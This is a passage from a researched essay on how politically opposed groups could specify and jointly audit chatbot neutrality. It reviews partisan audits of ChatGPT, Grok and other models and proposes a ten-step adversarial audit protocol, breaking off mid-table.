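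The other two rules call for presenting both sides, which is right for the question as a whole, but a good answer also contains factual claims. If the paragraph against the tax says that prices have no effect on how much fuel people burn, that claim is false even if the answer is balanced. Stray and colleagues argue that most controversies mix facts with values, partly because people hold different values about which sources and methods to trust. A fact–value rule is therefore more useful when the model applies it to each part of an answer instead of classifying whole questions as factual or value-based.

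#### Does a minimum wage cost jobs?

All three rules have trouble with the question of whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Some studies of past increases found job losses and others found few or none, depending on the size of the increase and on local wages. Because economists disagree, each side can choose its own experts under the expert-consensus rule. The public-disagreement rule gives "it reduces employment" and "it doesn't" equal standing whether the proposal is for $9 an hour or $40, which is unfair to supporters of a small increase and to opponents of a huge one.

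Under the fact–value rule, the question is factual and requires a plain answer. But "yes" would be unfair to progressives, and "no" would be unfair to conservatives. An honest answer gives the range of findings, explains why they differ, and says what they suggest about the amount the user has in mind. Whether the federal minimum should rise to $15, the question in the PARETO survey, is a separate matter because it also depends on how people weigh higher pay for many workers against lost jobs for some.

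#### A combined rule

The following clause takes something from each rule:

> The model separates the factual parts of a question from the value parts. It states a fact plainly if the evidence is strong and no significant scientific body disputes it. If the evidence is mixed, it gives the range of findings, weighted by their strength. On the value parts, it presents the named positions fairly and recommends none. A public register lists the questions whose classification the parties dispute.

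The test for facts adapts Ofcom's guidance, which suggests asking whether science has established the point and whether established political parties or significant scientific institutions appear to challenge it. It also says that a controversy can continue even when most of the audience agrees, and that a broadcaster doesn't always need to include an opposing view that contradicts established fact.

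The draft leaves out political parties because in the United States that condition would let a party make a fact count as unsettled by denying it. President Trump, for example, called climate change a hoax in an interview, and Ofcom investigated its broadcast in Britain. *British Ofcom Investigates Airing of Trump Interview Calling Climate Change a “Hoax”* (Turley, 2026) treats that investigation as part of a British "censorship system". The censorship objection is weaker against a specification for chatbots, because it restricts only what the model asserts in its own voice. Trump could still call climate change a hoax, and a user could still ask for an essay that agrees.

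Conservatives could also object that scientific institutions lean left and that the clause gives those institutions the final word. One response is to let each side nominate half of a classification panel and to call a fact settled only when a majority of each half agrees. Either half could then block any inconvenient fact, but the draft limits the damage by putting blocked questions on the register, where the model still has to weigh findings by their strength. Blocking a fact would therefore lengthen the model's answer without giving a weak claim equal standing. The panel would also need to require published evidence for an objection, so that a side could not move a fact to the register merely because it disliked it.

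Under the clause, a model would answer yes on warming, present both sides' arguments on the carbon tax with their factual claims checked, and report a range of findings on jobs. Agreeing on the clause would be much harder for election disputes, where it would have to rely on courts and election officials instead of scientific bodies. Few Democrats would sign a specification unless it classified the result of the 2020 election as settled, which many of Trump's supporters would not accept.

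### What to call things

The medical example needs a clause of its own, because a name can favour one side without being false:

The model uses legal names and the plain descriptions on an agreed list when it writes in its own voice. It keeps the user's term in text it writes for that user, and it explains each side's term when the wording itself is in dispute.

Under an expert-consensus rule, the model would say "gender-affirming care". Opponents would object that the phrase assumes the treatment is beneficial. A public-disagreement rule would require both sides' terms, and supporters would object if one of them was "mutilation". With a plain description, such as "puberty blockers and hormones for minors with gender dysphoria", readers at least learn what the treatment is.

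Even that wording may not satisfy everyone. Supporters can argue that avoiding the profession's own term makes ordinary medicine sound suspect, while some opponents reject the diagnosis or would write "children" instead of "minors". The wording for taxes is easier to settle because "estate tax" is the legal name, and a conservative who calls it the "death tax" can still have the model use that phrase when it drafts a speech for them.

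Opponents should agree on the list of terms before the test, because a general instruction to use neutral or accurate ones would leave each choice to the grader. Trans Media Watch, a British group that monitors coverage of trans people, makes a similar complaint about the word "due" in Ofcom's code. It writes that, in many complainants' experience, Ofcom's view of impartiality and accuracy may not reflect that of minorities.

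### Disclosure, tolerances and correction

The clause on system prompts would go further than the federal rules, which let agencies ask for the prompts but don't require anyone to publish them:

> The developer publishes every standing instruction that affects political answers, with the date of each change. An inspector acceptable to both sides reads any text that the developer withholds for security. A political slant still breaches this specification even if the developer has disclosed it.

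Either side could then spot an instruction like the one xAI gave Grok. Developers will object that a published prompt helps people evade safety rules, so the draft allows for an inspector. A prompt with no such instruction is also only weak evidence of neutrality, because training can produce the same slant.

Unlike the British model, a chatbot specification has to include numerical tolerances. In a letter to the Daily Telegraph, Ofcom wrote that due impartiality is not "a mathematical construct" that gives each view equal airtime. Judging each case on its facts is reasonable for a single broadcast, but a chatbot gives millions of answers, and a slight preference that is undetectable in any single answer may be obvious in the totals.

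> On held-out matched requests, the model's refusal rates for the two sides differ by at most 2 percentage points overall and 5 points on any named topic. The model treats the two sides differently in at most 4% of pairs. The parties fix these limits, the grader and the number of requests before anyone sees a result.

The invented model in the earlier refusal example would fail, since it had a gap of 3 points and treated 6% of pairs differently. Fixed limits stop a hostile official from rejecting a model on a whim or a friendly one from approving it without scrutiny. But any particular number is somewhat arbitrary. A group that cares mainly about abortion may not accept a 5-point gap on that topic, and checking a stricter limit would require a much larger test.

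Ofcom's record also shows why the correction clause needs a fixed trigger. The regulator at first declined to investigate TalkTV over claims such as "CO2 is not a threat to the planet". It reversed that decision after more than 15,000 people emailed, according to Down To Earth's *UK’s broadcasting regulator Ofcom to investigate climate misinformation and bias*. By September 2026 it had ten open investigations into the same broadcaster, as The New World's *How toxic Talk become Britain's most investigated channel* (2026) reports. The investigations may well be justified, but a system that responds to the volume of complaints favours the side that can organise more of them.

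> Anyone may report a suspected breach. The tester repeats the request and its counterpart 20 times each. If the difference exceeds the agreed limit, the developer publishes the breach within 7 days. It fixes the model and repeats the full test within 30 days. The neutrality claim is suspended in the meantime.

One well-documented complaint from either side would then count as much as 15,000 emails. The public notice resembles the quick on-air correction that Ofcom's rules say broadcasters should normally make after a significant mistake in news. Developers may object that retraining takes longer than 30 days and that a hurried change to the system prompt could introduce a new slant. They could take longer under this draft, but they couldn't advertise the model as neutral in the meantime.

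### More than two parties

American tests usually compare two sides, but a Dutch or Norwegian specification has to cover many parties. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* offers a way to do this with real votes. Its benchmarks contain 2,701 motions and 15 parties from the Netherlands, 10,584 and 9 from Norway, and 2,480 and 10 from Spain. The model sees only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because persuasive language in the preamble could influence its vote.

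They then placed parties and models on two scales, one for economic policy and one for cultural issues such as immigration and civil liberties. In the Dutch results, models were close to the progressive parties on economics but nearer to moderate or mildly traditional parties on culture. A single left–right score would have hidden that difference. The models were small or old (the best known is GPT-3.5), so the method is more useful today than the scores.

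Paired tests become unwieldy with this many parties. Two parties make one pair, but 15 make 105 (15 × 14 / 2). The parliamentary study avoids this by comparing each party with a common baseline. The model votes on the same motion once with no party named and once for each party that might have proposed it. For party *x* and *n* motions, the bias index is:

EBI(x) = (100 / n) × Σ [R(x, i) − R(–, i)]

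R is 1 if the model votes for motion *i* and 0 if it votes against, and the dash means the prompt names no party. In a hypothetical example, a model supports 50% of motions when the prompt names no party, 48% when it attributes them to party A and 40% when it attributes them to party B. The indices are −2 and −10, so naming party B lowers support by 8 points more than naming party A does. A multi-party specification could limit the difference between the highest and lowest index. In the study, right-conservative and far-right parties had the most consistently negative indices.

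The clause on sides also needs to change. Many parties in a 15-party parliament will fall below 10%, so a threshold based on party support would exclude them. Grouping parties by their position on each issue works better, because the 15 usually divide into a few camps on a given motion, and the camps change from one motion to the next. For balanced answers, Stray and colleagues' definition can extend to several groups. One version would score each answer by its approval in the group that likes it least, then pick the answer with the highest score.

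A developer that promised equal help to small parties, such as the Greens or Plaid Cymru, might have to collect extra text from them. *ParliaBench* (2025) tested models that researchers had trained further on British parliamentary speeches. It reports that the models imitated the Conservatives and Labour reliably, helped by the two parties' large shares of the training data (58.9% and 24.3%), and it suggests collecting more text from under-represented parties.

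### What could opponents sign now?

Political opponents in the United States could probably agree to most of the procedural clauses today, because neither side knows in advance which side those clauses will benefit. They would have to leave parts of the other clauses open.

| Clause | Could sign now | Could only list as disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and version | The whole clause | Nothing major |
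| Sides | Named positions on familiar issues, such as gun control | The threshold for small groups, and which democratic principles are beyond debate |
| Equal help | Requests to argue either side of a value dispute | Topics where they disagree about the strength of the evidence |
| Refusals | Reporting by side, and equal treatment of requests they consider equally harmful | Requests whose harm they rate differently |
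| Unrequested opinions | No volunteered views on the named issues | Moral questions that one side considers closed |
| Contested questions | Separating facts from values, and plain answers to facts that both halves of the panel accept | Every question on the register, probably including the 2020 election |
| Loaded terms | Legal names and agreed descriptions | Many terms for abortion and gender |
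| User-chosen slant | Labels, equal options and unchanged facts | Whether a model may adapt to politics it has inferred |
| System prompts | Publication, with an inspector for withheld text | How much a developer may withhold |
| Numerical tolerances | Fixing the limits before the test | The limits for the most sensitive topics |
| Correction | A fixed trigger, public notice and deadlines | Penalties beyond losing the claim |

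Auditors could test a developer's model on the agreed parts straight away, as long as the developer reported the disputed parts separately. Suppose a model passes 98% of the agreed pairs, but the parties have set aside a fifth of all pairs as disputed, including those on abortion. A buyer who sees only the 98% could easily believe that it covers abortion. The neutrality claim should therefore state both figures and name the disputed topics.

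## What have audits by partisan groups found, and who believes them?

Conservative groups that test chatbots usually report a left-wing slant. Their evidence ranges from a study that published about 100,000 chatbot answers to a test in which someone typed one question into six chatbots. A partisan auditor can still be right, but opponents have more reason to accept its findings if the auditor published its data, asked comparable questions about both sides, and used a standard it would also apply to its own views.

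### Four measures and open data

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published one of the more thorough of these audits in January 2025. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, tested 20 chatbot models, six raw models and two experimental models with deliberate slants, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. He used four measures:

- Vocabulary: how often a model uses two-word phrases that one party favours in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans
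- Policy advice: 30 recommendations on each of 27 topics, which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini labelled left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning
- Sentiment: 15 texts about each of 290 public figures, which GPT-4o mini labelled positive, neutral or negative
- Questionnaires: three political quizzes, ten times each

On average, the chatbots came out left of centre on all four. A progressive could object that the vocabulary measure puts zero in the wrong place. RightwingGPT used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones, so ordinary English may contain more of the Democrats' phrases ("health insurance") than of the Republicans' ("balanced budget"). Rozado raises this possibility himself. He also checked the measure on a million news articles, and its scores correlated strongly with the bias ratings that AllSides, a media-rating company, gives the outlets (r = 0.80). That supports the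 order in which the measure ranks outlets but not the position of its zero, because adding the same amount to every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

The sentiment measure compares texts about real politicians, who differ in more than their party. If one party's politicians had been through more scandals, accurate texts about them would be more negative.

The direction of the lean is fairly well supported, because the four measures have different weaknesses. Rozado published his prompts, the answers and the labels, so sceptics can relabel the answers themselves instead of trusting him or the institute.

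His ranking of the models is much weaker. He standardised the four scores and averaged them, which shows how the models compare with each other but not how far each is from neutral. The smaller version of Google's Gemma 1.1 ranked as the least biased chatbot, while a larger version came 16th. A small model may score near the centre because its answers are erratic, as Rozado suspects is the case with the raw models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash came last, but a later Gemini model gave the most balanced answers in the Washington Post's 2026 test. Rozado concedes that a different mix of methods might have produced a different ranking.

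### One researcher, counted twice

Veterans of President Trump's first administration founded the America First Policy Institute (AFPI). Burtell and Mahmood (2026) ran no tests for AFPI's March brief, *AI Transparency*, though it is often treated as an audit. Their main figure is that 23 of 24 models leaned left on 11 political questionnaires, and the exception had been trained to lean right. The figure comes from an earlier study by Rozado, so the two institutes' reports don't independently confirm each other. It also rests entirely on questionnaires, a method that Rozado's 2025 study criticises.

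News coverage can hide this. Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* says a new AFPI report, apparently this brief, found that most AI platforms lean left, and quotes Burtell as saying "What we found was a general ideological bias". A reader would reasonably assume that AFPI had tested the models.

Some of the brief's other evidence shows less than Burtell and Mahmood claim. They list as left-wing bias a result in which an unnamed AI system valued Nigerian lives about 20 times as much as American ones. That would be alarming, but it is a preference between nationalities, not American parties. They also say there is evidence that executives deliberately bias their models, and cite an exchange in which the investor Paul Graham suggested biasing ChatGPT toward "better policies" and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied "thanks for the feature request; we'll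 do it". The reply reads like a joke, and they give no evidence that OpenAI acted on the suggestion.

The brief's main proposal doesn't depend on these figures. Burtell and Mahmood want Congress to require the largest developers to publish specifications and neutrality test results, without dictating what political position a model should take. A progressive who rejects all the figures could still support this, because it would expose a right-wing instruction in Grok as readily as a left-wing one in ChatGPT.

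### When the auditor has an answer in mind

The Media Research Center (MRC) publishes small tests much more often, through its site NewsBusters and its division MRC Free Speech America (2026). In most of the tests below, MRC asked ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI one question. The First Amendment test covered only Claude, and the entry on Trump gives only ChatGPT's rating.

| 2026 test | Question | Answers | What MRC objected to |
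|---|---|---|---|
| January | Should AI incorporate the First Amendment into its policies? | Claude: "not directly", then more favourable when pressed | Claude's distance from the First Amendment |
| 2 March | Is Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth right that AI contractors must support all legal defence programmes? | Grok: yes; the others hedged or described the dispute | The five that didn't say yes |
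| 11 March | Should the US adopt a digital ID? | ChatGPT: no; no definite "no" from the others | Answers that gave both sides of a follow-up question on free speech |
| September | How great a threat to democracy is Trump, from 1 to 10? | ChatGPT: 9 | The rating |
| November | Should people have to show photo ID to vote? | ChatGPT: no; none of the others said no | ChatGPT's "no" |

MRC's standard changes with the topic, and a chatbot that always satisfied MRC would be conservative rather than neutral. Ruiz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is ONLY Top AI Model to Say ‘No’ to Photo ID*, faults ChatGPT for taking a side on voter ID. But MRC Free Speech America (2026), which calls digital ID "dystopian", treated ChatGPT's equally definite "no" to digital ID as agreement. Dan Schneider, the group's vice president, accused Claude of "absurd fence-sitting" on a question about Hegseth "with an obvious answer".

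Ruiz adds that most Americans support photo ID. If a neutral chatbot had to endorse every policy that most Americans support, it would also have to endorse background checks for all gun buyers.

MRC's counts depend on its own classifications. In the Hegseth test, it counted 20 "leftist" sources and three right-of-centre ones across five chatbots, but it put PBS, Politico and the Washington Post in the same group as the World Socialist Web Site. In the digital ID test, it reported that Meta AI "flat out refused" to answer, but the chatbot's reply, "Something went wrong. Please log in or try again", looks like a technical fault.

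Single questions also can't show how often a chatbot takes sides. In a hypothetical audit, a group asks six chatbots 20 questions each, and each answer has a 2% chance of being badly slanted. The group has a 91% chance of getting at least one badly slanted answer. If it publishes only that one, readers can't tell whether the rate is 2% or 80%.

Still, some of MRC's examples are real failures. ChatGPT's "no" on voter ID conflicts with OpenAI's aim of objectivity by default. *AI, ChatGPT, And Its Anti-Trump Propaganda* (Lord, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave a ten only to Hitler, and said it gave Trump a nine rather than a ten because institutions had constrained him. Pariseau notes that OpenAI didn't deny the result.

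MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that on four consecutive days in December 2025, ChatGPT also wrongly denied that the conservative activist Charlie Kirk had been assassinated three months earlier. It isn't clear that the error had a political cause, because a model that didn't search the web and whose training data ended before September would have denied anyone's assassination that month.

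The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, got a different result about the same killing. It asked for a recent assassination "motivated by right-wing ideology", and chatbots including one powered by ChatGPT named Kirk's. Gemini placed the September murder in the first half of 2025, which is wrong regardless of the killer's motive. But the question presupposed a right-wing killer. A fairer test would also have asked for a left-wing assassination, to see whether the chatbots would accept that premise too.

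### Tests from the other direction

Democrats have studied chatbots for a more practical purpose, winning elections. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a project advised by David Plouffe, who managed Barack Obama's 2008 campaign. The chatbots wouldn't endorse a candidate or predict a winner. When the researchers asked about candidates' platforms and promises, such as when comparing Georgia's Jon Ossoff and Mike Collins, the answers reflected the quality of each candidate's online presence.

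This could also explain some apparent slant, since a candidate with a detailed website may get a fuller answer regardless of party. An auditor comparing two candidates would need to check what each has published.

Journalists who test chatbots can overlook this kind of explanation. Fox News asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude for the latest developments involving Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, and concluded that the chatbots largely ignored crude comments he had posted on Reddit. By Fox's account, ChatGPT did mention that his old posts were back at the centre of the campaign, and Gemini mentioned scrutiny of his "past online footprint". The missing details came from Fox's reporting that week, which the chatbots may not have found. Fox did not report asking a matching question about a Republican with a scandal.

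Two groups that work on elections and democracy tested accuracy instead of slant. States United's *AI and Elections* covers ChatGPT and Google AI. According to CyberScoop, the group collected nearly 1,000 answers in six swing states in 2025 and found verifiable errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google AI's. In a 2026 retest in three of the states, it found no errors from either. But ISD (2026), a group that studies extremism, reports that leading chatbots often give outdated, unclear or inaccurate answers about elections. Both findings may be right, because an unclear answer needn't contain a verifiable error.

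Neither result shows which side the mistakes favour. States United did include a useful check by running some Google AI tests from accounts with a history of visiting election-sceptical websites. Comparing those answers with answers from accounts without a history could show whether Google AI gives such users different answers.

Some of the evidence that Grok leans right comes from Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mostly right. Forum AI also found that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or sources, but the share that were biased may be lower, because one poor source could be enough to fail an answer.

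A progressive could also use MRC's own transcript to argue that Grok leans right. Grok agreed with Hegseth and argued that weakening US defence to satisfy companies "risks American lives". MRC praised the answer, but it breaks a rule against taking sides just as ChatGPT's "no" on voter ID does. One answer is weak evidence of either model's political leaning, though. A progressive counterpart to Rozado's study would need thousands of answers and a published dataset.

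### NewsGuard and the auditor's reputation

NewsGuard presents itself as nonpartisan, but conservatives dispute that. In its September 2026 audit, nearly half of the chatbots' election answers cited partisan sites that pose as local newspapers. An opponent can check this result more easily than most audit results, by opening the cited sites and finding out who runs them. The percentage is more open to dispute because it depends on which questions NewsGuard asked and which sites it classed as partisan.

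MRC objects to NewsGuard itself. NewsBusters' *OpenAI Chatbot CAUGHT Touting Legacy Media, So-Called Media Ratings Firms Ad Fontes* quotes Schneider calling NewsGuard and a competitor "the most radicalized left-wing media ratings firms". MRC's evidence is that outlets that AllSides considers left-leaning had an average NewsGuard score of 91% in December 2023, which MRC considers disproportionately favourable.

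Conservatives make a similar argument about chatbots. MRC Free Speech America (2025) reports a test by the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, in which chatbots rated think tanks, including the institute itself. Left-leaning think tanks averaged 4.4 for research quality, and right-leaning ones averaged 3. Both arguments assume that the two sides' institutions deserve equal scores. That may be true, but showing it would require an independent measure of quality, such as error counts by reviewers who don't know which institution they are judging.

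Even if NewsGuard's scores favour the left, the objection only partly applies to its chatbot audit, because someone who misjudges the reliability of Fox News can still correctly identify a fake local newspaper.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest. It sells reliability ratings and, according to the Pew Research Center, is launching a news chatbot that uses only sources NewsGuard has rated as reliable. That product benefits when other chatbots look worse. MRC has its own interest, since its mission is to combat media and Big Tech "censorship" and its articles urge readers to lobby Congress.

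### What opposed auditors agree on

The clearest agreement is about fake local news. In November 2026 the conservative site Legal Insurrection published Smith (2026), *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats*, which relays an investigation by NPR. Many conservatives consider NPR liberal. It found that ChatGPT had cited fake local sites promoting Democrats before the midterms, and that nobody knew who ran them. These may not be the sites in NewsGuard's audit, but the complaint is the same. Smith had a partisan reason to believe NPR, because the sites helped Democrats, but he still accepted a finding from a source that his readers may distrust. Checking that finding doesn't require anyone to judge how slanted an answer is.

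Observers on opposing sides also agree that Grok is to the right of its main competitors, which MRC treats as a virtue and progressives as a fault. They can therefore accept the same measurement and still disagree about which chatbot is neutral.

### What companies and officials do with the complaints

Google acted quickly in two cases where its AI produced obvious falsehoods. Burtell and Mahmood recount that in 2024 Google apologised and replaced its image generator within three weeks, after the tool depicted the Founding Fathers as black women. In 2025 it withdrew a model from one of its products after the model invented criminal allegations against the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn.

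Companies tend to answer complaints about slant in more general terms. Google told Fox News that Gemini is "designed to offer neutral responses", and OpenAI told MRC that ChatGPT is designed to be objective. OpenAI has also claimed a 30% reduction in bias, but MRC Free Speech America (2025) rejected that claim within a week, pointing to other studies of the new model.

Flood (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT pivots after previously putting Trump alongside Putin as top threats*, reports that ChatGPT's rating of Trump changed after Fox News asked about MRC's test. OpenAI may have corrected the answer, or the model may have answered differently by chance. Repeating the question many times and asking about other leaders would help distinguish a general fix from a patch for one embarrassing question.

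OpenAI has also held sessions with groups from across the political spectrum. Such sessions can reveal objections that a company's staff would miss, but outsiders can judge the sessions' effect only if the company publishes what each group asked for and what it changed in response.

Ordinary users may not share the auditors' suspicions. MRC cites interviews by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation with more than 50 chatbot users in the United States and India, who generally trusted chatbots and distrusted the news media. MRC presents this as the view of most AI users in both countries, but there were too few interviews to establish that.

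Officials have taken the complaints more seriously. MRC's reports contributed to an investigation by Missouri's attorney general, who wrote to AI companies about their chatbots' answers on Trump. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes this as political pressure. Two First Amendment experts told Platformer that the companies are on solid legal ground because of *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials can't coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. The threat of an investigation also makes any later correction harder to trust. If OpenAI changed how ChatGPT ranks presidents, progressives could reasonably suspect that it had given in to pressure, even if the new answers were more balanced.

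## How could opposed groups run one audit together?

Opposed groups could run one audit together if they agreed on the questions, graders and pass mark before either saw a result, and if neither could stop publication. The Manhattan Institute, the Media Research Center (MRC) and States United each made these choices alone. Some academic studies have shared part of the work. Goldfarb and colleagues had experts from several political camps write the grading rules, and Stray and colleagues had people on both sides rate the answers. But the researchers controlled both studies, so a sceptic still has to trust them, whereas in a joint audit the sceptic's side would have half the control.

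Psychologists have practised a version of this for 25 years, and the social network X applies a related idea every day.

### Rivals who agree on the test first

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as an alternative to exchanging hostile papers. In an adversarial collaboration, two researchers who disagree design an experiment together, state their predictions, and run the experiment with the help of a neutral arbiter.

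Barbara Mellers arbitrated when Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig tested a famous reasoning error in 2001. People who read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, often judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig expected the error to disappear if the question asked how many of 100 such women fit each description. He also thought some people misread "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group.

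Asking for numbers was not enough to remove the error. It disappeared with Hertwig's clearer wordings, but only after the researchers took out unrelated filler questions. Kahneman and Hertwig interpreted these results differently, and their joint article with Mellers included both interpretations.

Later collaborations have a mixed record. In 2023 Kahneman, Mellers and Matthew Killingsworth settled a dispute about whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. They found that happiness kept rising with income for most people and levelled off only among the unhappiest. In 2025 a large collaboration on two theories of consciousness published results that contradicted predictions of both, and neither camp gave up its theory. Kahneman came to think that opponents rarely change their minds.

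Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, who run a project on adversarial collaboration at the University of Pennsylvania, still recommend the method. Researchers who work only with allies can easily choose tests that favour their own hypothesis, and an opponent has good reason to object to such tests. A joint audit could bring the same benefit even if neither group changed its opinion of ChatGPT, because they would at least be arguing about the same numbers.

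The comparison between scientists and campaign groups is weakest on incentives. A scientist who rejects an agreed test may lose colleagues' respect, while a campaign group that rejects an audit may gain donors. A joint audit would therefore need a binding contract as well as goodwill.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

On X, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. This system, Community Notes, publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. The basic model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

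r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Ratings are 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful). μ is the general average, i(u) is how generous the rater is, and i(n) is how helpful the note is to raters of every outlook. The last term covers outlook. A rater is inclined to like the note if f(u) and f(n) have the same sign and to dislike it if the signs differ. The model uses the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier on i(n) than on the outlook terms, so the model attributes ratings to the rater's outlook where it can. In the basic version, X publishes a note when i(n) reaches about 0.40.

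Suppose μ is 0.3, every rater is equally generous (i(u) = 0), and f(u) is +0.8 for raters on the left and −0.8 for raters on the right. Note A has f(n) = 0.5 and note B has f(n) = 0.

| | Left rater | Right rater | Average of ten left raters and one right rater | i(n) | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.10 | No |
| Note B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.42 | Yes |

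A simple average would put the partisan note slightly ahead because the left has more raters, but the algorithm publishes only note B. Raters don't have to tell X which party they support, because the algorithm infers each rater's outlook from past ratings.

The system works poorly on polarised topics, where accurate notes often fail to win approval from both sides. In October 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, examined 283 misleading posts about US elections for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. For 209 of the posts (74%), X had not shown those notes to all users. When a note is missing, readers can't tell whether it was false or one side just disliked it. Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) found that participants in an early version of the system were more likely to rate a note as unhelpful when its author was a political opponent.

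A joint audit could require each side to approve the results. But it would have to publish disagreements, because otherwise a side could hide an unwelcome result by refusing to approve it.

### A protocol in ten steps

Suppose a conservative group and a progressive group want to test whether a chatbot helps both sides equally with requests to argue a position. The numbers below are illustrative.

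1. The groups choose each other and an arbiter. Each needs enough standing on its own side for its signature to persuade people there. The arbiter holds the data and runs the test, so both groups must be able to veto a candidate.

2. They agree on the claim. They take its wording from the specification, name the product and version, and record the result that each group expects.

3. Each group writes 300 pairs of prompts. The arbiter draws the topics and kinds of task at random from an agreed list, which limits each group's freedom to pick its favourite scandal. The author drafts both requests in a pair, and the other group may reword the one that represents its side.

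4. Each group strikes 45 of the other's pairs without giving a reason, much as lawyers in American courts can dismiss a few jurors. This leaves 510.

5. Reviewers from both sides certify the pairs as matched. They don't know which group wrote a pair, and they check whether the two requests have the same tone, difficulty and potential for harm. A pair needs a majority on each side. Suppose 500 survive.

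6. The arbiter picks 100 pairs at random to publish as practice material and seals the other 400 as held-out prompts. The arbiter also publishes a cryptographic hash of the sealed file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

7. Within a few days, the arbiter collects answers from the public product through ordinary accounts. Each request goes into a new conversation, and the two requests in a pair come from different accounts on the same day.

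8. Panels from both sides grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The arbiter sorts raters by their position on each issue, as in the PARETO survey. For every pair, 15 raters from each side read both answers in random order and say whether they are equally good or one side got better help. The majority view is the panel's verdict.

9. The arbiter applies the agreed pass mark.

10. The arbiter publishes the prompts, answers, ratings and struck pairs, along with a dissent of limited length from any group that wants one. The next audit then needs new prompts.

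Collecting answers from the public product matters because a company adds system prompts, filters and search to the bare model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, similarly warns that an evaluator who tests only an AI agent's underlying model may miss the effect of the surrounding software, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

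The blinding in step 8 is incomplete. Raters can see which side an essay argues for, and frequent users of a chatbot may recognise its style. Raters would still have less to react to than readers who know they are judging Grok or ChatGPT.

AI graders would be cheaper than human panels, but the groups would fight over which model to use. When Vlahos and colleagues had Claude and DeepSeek judge Wikipedia and Grokipedia, Claude was much stricter, so a group that wanted a model to fail would nominate Claude. The developer's own model is also a poor choice. Grok rated Grokipedia, which it wrote, as only 0.04 points more biased than Wikipedia, compared with 0.24 points when Claude was the judge. An AI grader could still help as a check on the human panels.

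### How the participants could cheat

A group can try its draft prompt pairs on the public chatbot and submit only those that produce unequal answers. Suppose the conservative group submits 60 such pairs. If the progressive group recognises them all, it can strike 45. Even if the other 15 all end up among the 400 sealed pairs, they can lower the chatbot's pass rate by at most 3.75 percentage points.

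However, the strikes help only if the progressive group wants to use them, and it has no duty to protect the developer. Conservatives might submit pairs that make the chatbot look left-wing, while progressives submit pairs that make it look right-wing. If neither group struck the other's pairs, the model would fail the audit for both left-wing and right-wing bias.

The developer therefore needs some defence. After the arbiter collects the answers and before grading starts, the developer could have a short period to argue that particular pairs don't match. The arbiter would decide, and publish the argument. The developer should not get strikes, because it would use them on its weakest topics.

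The groups could also take some prompts from real users, as Stray and colleagues did with Reddit posts. Real questions rarely come in matched pairs, so the groups would have to write the counterparts, but neither group could invent an entire exchange to suit itself.

A group that expects to lose may withdraw and call the audit rigged. The contract could let groups withdraw only until the arbiter seals the prompts. After that, a group could write a dissent, but it couldn't remove its name or stop publication. Each group could also pay a deposit that it gets back when it signs the results or files its dissent.

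Developers can cheat in a different way, by training the model on the 100 published pairs, but comparing its results on the published and sealed pairs can expose this. Because the arbiter split the pairs at random, a model should do about equally well on both sets. If it passes 98 of the 100 published pairs but 340 of the 400 sealed ones (85%), the 13-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer probably trained the model on the published pairs or on something very similar.

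The sealed set could leak. Both groups have seen most of the prompts, and a group that likes a chatbot's politics could send them to its developer. If only a few days pass between sealing and collection, the developer has little time to retrain the model but could still change its system prompt. To check for this, the arbiter could add a few dozen pairs that neither group has seen and test whether the model does noticeably worse on them than on the rest.

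### Planted answers that expose a dishonest panel

The simplest way for a panel to sabotage the audit is to mark every answer as biased. This is less likely if the arbiter recruits the raters from the public. But a group may insist on nominating its own experts, or its supporters may join the panel intending to sabotage the audit.

Statistical correction helps when graders are merely strict. Vlahos and colleagues give each AI judge its own constant in their regression, which accounts for how favourably that judge tends to rate articles. The term i(u) in Community Notes does much the same for human raters. But subtracting a constant doesn't help when a panel gives every answer the same verdict, because no differences are left to separate good answers from bad ones.

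The arbiter can expose such a panel by mixing control pairs, whose slant is known, in with the real ones. The two essays are equally good in some control pairs, while in others the arbiter has weakened one essay, for instance by removing its best statistic. The arbiter could have an AI model write the essays to order, as Stray and colleagues did. To avoid relying on its own opinion of their slant, the arbiter could keep only the control pairs classified the same way by separate test groups from both sides.

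Suppose the conservative panel receives 20 control pairs whose two items are equally good and 20 that favour the left. The table shows how often an honest panel and a dishonest panel would say that a pair favours the left.

| | Equally good pairs | Pairs that favour the left | Difference between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest panel | 3 of 20 (15%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 75 points |
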